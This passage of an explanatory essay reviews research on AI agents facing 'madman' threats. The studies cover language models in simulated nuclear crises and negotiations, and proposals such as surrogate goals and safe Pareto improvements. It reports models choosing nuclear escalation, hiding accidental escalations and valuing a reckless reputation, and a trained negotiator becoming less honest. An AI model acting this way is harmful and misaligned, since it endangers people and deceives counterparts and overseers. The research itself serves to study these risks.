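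The scoring also encouraged nuclear use. A threat to destroy cities earned much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so threats alone were worth less than they might be in a real crisis. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. According to the appendices, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action it was supposed to announce. A signal could build or damage a reputation, but it couldn't deter the opponent's move that turn, which makes the games a poor test of a strategy that depends on frightening opponents in advance.

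### How much of the madness was in the script

Payne assigned part of the madman persona. One of the two fictional leaders, Premier Beta, had a biography that mentioned "unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing" and a decision style called "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated the second phrase in its private reasoning. When Claude played Beta against a copy of itself, it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability would keep the other side guessing.

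Beta's opponents read a matching intelligence assessment, which described his risk tolerance as "dangerously high". GPT-5.2 used the same words about Gemini. Payne says the models' assessments of one another emerged organically, but here GPT-5.2 seems to have repeated its briefing. So we can't tell how much of Gemini's reputation came from its own play.

The script doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, because each model played both leaders and Payne reports that the differences between models persisted whichever side they took. GPT-5.2 was given the same biography but never treated unpredictability as a strategy. Payne also mentions an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's models were cooperative.

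Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once. Its reasoning refers to Beta as the enemy, so it must have been playing President Alpha, whose biography describes him as cautious and deliberative. The choice seems out of character for Alpha, but both leaders were told in the scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive, while whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". Choosing war therefore looks more like acting on the briefing than like madness.

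GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other, but the simulation randomly replaced 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions with something more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced was told. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider it. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each wrote that an accident might usefully make them look like madmen. Their opponents tended to read accidents as deliberate aggression, which shows how a reputation for recklessness could make it harder to convince an opponent that a real accident was unintended.

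Games between copies of the same model give some idea of what happens when two madmen meet. Two copies of Gemini reached the nuclear level on the first turn and finished in nine turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude finished in seven turns, and each rated the other's threats as highly credible, which may have made them escalate faster. Each pairing played only one game, so these results are suggestive at best.

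All three companies have since released newer models, as Payne expected. He also acknowledged that 21 games were too few to establish every finding with confidence.

### Do the personalities last?

Another experiment suggests that the madman label may not describe Gemini 3 Flash well outside Payne's game. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and seven other models the last move in a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. Even when its side was already winning easily, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs. Gemini 3 Flash launched in 79 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

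GPT-5.2 was therefore more ready to launch than the supposed madman. This fits its behaviour under Payne's deadlines, since the last move leaves no time to recover. The prompt also said that the leadership expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent when Touchent told it to write out its reasoning in English, but was 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese.

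Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose between fixed options in a much larger set of scenarios. A newer Gemini model, 3.1 Pro, was the most polarised in crises. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, 58 percent of the time, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 percent. This somewhat resembles Gemini's swings in Payne's games. But when Jensen and colleagues asked the models each question five times, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so some of what looks like a strategy of unpredictability may be randomness.

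The role a model is given also affects its recommendations. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. This makes the biography of Premier Beta more of a concern, because a model may act as it thinks that kind of leader would.

Payne's finding about deadlines has better support. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models fought in 65 percent of ordinary conflict games and in all 80 games where they knew play would stop after ten periods. Letting them communicate cut the rate to 42.5 percent. Pressure also tends to produce escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games, found that coercive framing raised escalation in all eight models tested.

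### Stubborn and angry negotiators

Ordinary bargaining avoids one weakness of the nuclear games, because both sides can gain from a deal. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models haggle over a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. People in the same situation typically settled at about $230,000. The models tended to make offers at one end of the range, even when the researchers changed which side had better alternatives or less time pressure. Given market information, pairs of GPT-4.1-nano agents settled at or near $235,000 even when the buyer was stronger, while pairs of GPT-4o-mini agents settled at $225,000 even when the seller was stronger.

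This rigidity isn't useful in bargaining. Schelling's house buyer fixed his price to make the seller concede, but these models hardly seemed to take their leverage into account, and some gave in too easily or revealed the lowest price they would accept. An agent like this might resist a madman because it misses the threat, or concede to someone with no power over it.

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) shows more directly what a madman might gain and lose. It had buyers and sellers negotiate over 350 products while acting angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy, or with no assigned emotion. Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast per round for angry buyers as for neutral ones. But angry buyers closed 0.39 percent of deals, compared with 15.33 percent for neutral buyers and 28.91 percent for happy ones.

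These rates look low partly because half the buyers had budgets below the seller's minimum, so no group could properly have exceeded 50 percent. The buyer also had the final say, and 87 percent of the angry buyers' negotiations ended in rejection. Anger led to concessions, as it did in the human experiments that McManus cites, but the angry buyers usually then rejected the offer. The written instruction for anger told agents to resist requests for discounts, which makes little sense for a buyer, but the deal rates were very similar when Luca and colleagues gave agents only the name of the emotion.

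Angry sellers show the trade-off more clearly. When they made a sale, their average markup was 17.8 percent over cost, compared with 12.8 percent for neutral sellers, but they sold only about half as often. Multiplying markup by sale rate gives roughly 1.1 percent per negotiation for angry sellers and 1.6 percent for neutral ones, so the higher price didn't make up for the lost sales.

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a game where a deal was always possible. The item cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer. Sellers told to be fiercely competitive got an average price of about 56, compared with 47.5 for sellers without a persona. Desperate buyers paid an average of 46.7, compared with 51 for buyers without a persona. These personas don't seem to have caused many negotiations to fail. Draws, which included failed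 negotiations, made up 4 percent of games for competitive sellers and 9 percent for sellers without a persona.

The difference may lie in the instructions. The desperate agents were told to be calculated performers who exaggerated their need, so they could stop once the price was good enough, whereas Luca and colleagues' angry buyers had to stay angry throughout. In one game, a competitive buyer accepted a pleading seller's last offer after reasoning that the seller "might walk away out of desperation or dignity". Feigned madness seems to have worked better than sincere madness, at least against these older models, which couldn't inspect one another to tell which kind they faced.

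Agents trained to win may not stay so flexible. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training a model for its bargaining payoff made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. When both sides trained together, they came to bargain aggressively rather than compromise, which favoured the seller and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents would have had.

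## Ways to discourage the strategy or limit the damage when it fails

An agent that faces a madman can refuse his demands often enough to make his threats unprofitable. Or it can let him keep what he gains from threats but arrange things so that his failed threats hurt nobody. Only refusal discourages the strategy, but a madman has less reason to resist the second approach.

### Giving in only some of the time

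An agent that always gives in to unfair demands will face more of them. It can discourage them without suffering the full damage of refusing every time by giving in with some probability, as discussed earlier for commitment races. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units, an even split is fair, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. If the other side demands 8, you accept with a probability just under 5/8, such as 62 percent. The demander then averages 8 × 0.62 = 4.96 units, slightly less than the 5 it could have had by asking for a fair share. You average 2 × 0.62 = 1.24 units, whereas you would get nothing by always refusing.

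In *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, Mikhail Samin defends this policy, which he borrowed from a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A reader suggested a simpler rule: accept with a probability equal to the share on offer. That also makes 5 the best demand, but it wastes more because it rejects more offers. It would accept an offer of 4 units out of 10 only 40 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent under the original rule.

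You can refuse less often if a fight would hurt the demander. If he would lose 10 units in a fight, as in the earlier game of Chicken, you could accept his demand for 8 just under five-sixths of the time, and his losses would cancel out his gains. But acting mad is meant to hide how much a fight would hurt. If he doesn't mind fighting, you have to refuse more often, and if he would enjoy a fight more than getting 5 units, no rate of refusal will deter him. Samin advises against ever giving in when you know nothing about the other side's payoffs. That avoids rewarding threats, but it means fighting every madman whose payoffs you don't know.

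The rule also works best when there is only one offer. A demander could ask for 9 and, if you refuse, settle for 5. If you accept the opening demand about half the time, he averages 7 and you average 3. One remedy is to haggle until he will go no lower and only then apply the rule. But people also improve their offers for honest reasons, such as learning that the goods are worth more than they thought, and you can't always tell this apart from a trick.

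Some opponents don't respond to incentives. Any sensible driver swerves for a boulder, because refusing to swerve doesn't deter boulders. This gives an opponent a reason to look like a boulder or to send a representative who has no authority to negotiate, and acting convincingly mad has much the same effect. Samin replies that an agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody created to influence it, which helps only if the agent can tell them apart.

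The objection from *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* still applies, because the other side may have committed earlier, expecting a different policy. For example, an AI that expects nine targets in ten to give in would value a demand for 8 units at 7.2 and commit to it. If it then meets agents that follow Samin's rule, both sides get nothing in about three encounters out of eight. The AI would have done slightly better by asking for 5, but it has already committed by the time it learns this.

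Targets and threateners have the same reason to fix their policies without looking at what the other side will do. A comment from CLR under *How to Give in to Threats* suggests that cooperation among targets, for example, might break this symmetry in their favour, but that other factors could favour threateners. The rule still seems better than refusing every threat, because it leads to fewer fights with opponents who committed too early, though it can't guarantee that there won't be any such opponents.

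A delay before commitments bind might help with early commitments. If demands took effect only after the other side had time to verify them, two AIs with incompatible demands would discover the clash before either was bound. But whichever backs down during the delay gets less, so they are still playing Chicken, and an AI that can skip the delay has a reason to do so. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that training models to avoid hasty commitments could make them put off commitments that would have made conflict safer.

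### Surrogate goals

Since no policy of refusal rules out fights, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also works on making them less harmful. One proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that attracts threats but can be thwarted without harming the agent's owner. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

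Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless Bob's AI agent takes his business out of the local market. Bob has already told the agent to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, and carrying out the threat still costs her $100. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

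If the advertising would cost Bob $500 and Alice carries out one threat in ten, a surrogate goal cuts his expected loss from carried-out threats from $50 per threat to zero. It does not discourage threats, because Alice still expects to spend $10 on each one and wins as many concessions as before, and Bob gives up just as much when his agent concedes.

This also makes the proposal easier for Alice to accept than a commitment by Bob never to give in, which would take away her leverage. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong her position is, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

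If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real advertising. He could also make the surrogate threat cheaper, for example by having the agent treat $95 burned like $100 of advertising. The discount would compensate Alice for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about burned money.

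### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is roughly an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Another is simulated war, in which two agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour its outcome instead of fighting. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent. Agents can benefit from an SPI even if they disagree about what is fair.

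An SPI doesn't always require changing an AI's goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs built from promises that others can check by watching what happens. In one kind, disarmament, a player promises not to take certain actions.

Renegotiation programs reduce the damage when demands clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands half the influence over those values. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each could instead submit a renegotiation program, which makes the same demand but adds a fallback that applies only if the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If they can't agree, each proposes that they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. If their proposals match, they still fight, but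 neither uses a doomsday device.

Neither agent lowers its demand in this example. DiGiovanni points out that more flexible programs risk being exploited, but a renegotiation program can avoid this by offering its fallback only to opponents that demand no more from it than they would have demanded from the original program.

### When agents would agree to one

Everyone gains if everyone adopts the same SPI, but each agent still has to want to adopt it. One obstacle is that agents may demand more when conflict does less damage. In the earlier example of two AIs dividing 100 units, demanding 60 was worth 42 on average, barely more than the safe 40, because a clash left both with nothing. If a fallback instead gives each AI 40 after a clash, and the chance that the other side yields is still 70 percent, demanding 60 is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54. Demanding 60 then beats asking for 40 even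 if the other side is very unlikely to yield, because a clash no longer leaves either AI with less than 40.

An agent can guard against this by joining only if the other side would make the same demands whether or not the agent joined. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence. It ensures that joining doesn't worsen the agent's bargaining position.

An opponent might also refuse to join and bargain harder against agents that use SPIs. An agent could discourage this by making the fallback available only to opponents that don't do it, but an opponent that knows the agent uses SPIs without knowing how its program works might still raise its demands. The agents might also insist on different SPIs, which would bring back the original bargaining problem.

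*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, gives conditions under which agents overcome all these obstacles. The resulting SPI leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand, so two AIs that each demand 60 would each get at least 40. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, and that each can verify exactly how the other would have responded to different commitments. They must also not expect opponents who refuse the SPI to punish them for using it. DiGiovanni reports that the core argument doesn't seem to need independent commitment, but CLR is still checking this.

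### A test with language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money exactly as they respond to ordinary threats. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in.

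They tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which trained the model to answer surrogate threats the way a model had answered ordinary ones. In the third, the model worked in separate steps, checking for a surrogate threat, rewriting any it found as an ordinary threat, and then answering the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth was the same but used a model trained to do the rewriting.

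Because the steps are separate, the model decides whether to give in without information showing that the threat is harmless. With that information, it might give in less often, and Alice would do better to go back to advertising.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, for example in a bush fire. A surrogate goal shouldn't make a model protect banknotes above everything else. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the models' choices in these scenarios.

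| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in choices when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three separate steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues measured how well the responses matched by averaging the squared difference between the two rates of giving in. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The estimated errors for those threats were below zero, which can happen because the estimates correct for sampling noise.

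The simple prompt had other side effects. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard capability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on capability scores. The three-step method seems the best choice, since it came close to fine-tuning on threats and interfered less with other behavior.

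These models are old: GPT-3.5 (fine-tuned in April 2024), a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and Claude 3 Opus (released in March 2024). GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. A model that treats every threat alike passes the test automatically, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before testing. Models that never concede, like those in Payne's nuclear games, would pass for this reason. They might also benefit most from a surrogate goal, since more of the threats against them would be carried out.

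The experiment shows that a model can be made to respond as a surrogate goal requires. Because it had no threatener that could choose between the two kinds of threat, it did not test whether this would lead anyone to burn money instead of attacking.

### What could go wrong

Alice will switch to burning money only if she believes Bob's agent cares about it. Bob may be able to show her the agent's code or training, though he might be reluctant, as governments would be with automated weapons. Surrogate goals could still be easier to verify than other SPIs. DiGiovanni suggests that if Bob delegates all his bargaining to the agent, Alice may only need to check that its goals have changed, not how it would have bargained in other circumstances.

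Bob must also not become more stubborn just because he expects threats to be harmless. If he knows that Alice will only burn money, he has a reason to tell his agent never to leave the market. Alice would then win fewer concessions with surrogate threats and might go back to advertising. This makes a surrogate goal awkward to combine with Samin's policy. Bob could refuse some threats and rely on the surrogate goal to limit the harm, but he would have to refuse only as often as he would if the threats were real.

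For the same reason, a surrogate goal may work only if Bob adopts it before he makes other bargaining commitments. If he already has the goal, he will set his demands carefully, because he cares about the threats they may provoke. If he sets his demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will protect him later, he has nothing to lose by asking for more.

Participation independence doesn't fully solve this problem. An AI might demand 60 percent whether or not its opponent joins an SPI, but only because it expected the opponent to join. If it had known that the opponent wouldn't, it would have demanded 50 percent. The higher demand makes real conflict more likely with opponents that don't use SPIs. DiGiovanni and others are considering a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, which would require the AI to demand 50 percent in this case. They haven't decided whether it is necessary.

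A spiteful threatener may not want a harmless substitute. If Alice values each dollar Bob loses at half a dollar of her own, spending $100 on the advertising gives her $250 worth of satisfaction, while burning the money gives her none. A threatener that doesn't understand surrogate goals may also ignore them. In that case, if Bob has made his agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, he may suffer more attacks than if he had left the agent unchanged.

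Some threats also have no obvious harmless equivalent. Bob's agent could answer hostile advertising with a campaign of its own, but it isn't clear what the matching response to burned money would be. A real threat might draw in a third party when a surrogate threat would not.

### Testing whether models would rule SPIs out

If SPIs benefit everyone, advanced AIs may adopt them without help. CLR agrees this is likely, but worries that AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake first. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

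CLR's 2026 agenda therefore includes tests of current models. Some check whether a model recommends commitments that could rule out SPIs, including at a user's request, or fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. Others check whether a model reasons confusedly about the other side's incentives, is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute, or makes high-stakes commitments without first looking for alternatives. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for the tests and a rough standard for which failures are unambiguously bad. The tests focus on clear mistakes because broader changes to how models bargain could backfire.

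By the summer, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make such commitments, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. It was also building a benchmark of how well models understand SPIs. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material. Progress is slow partly because so few people work on SPIs. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program*, CLR's notice for an online course, put the total at about two and a half full-time researchers.
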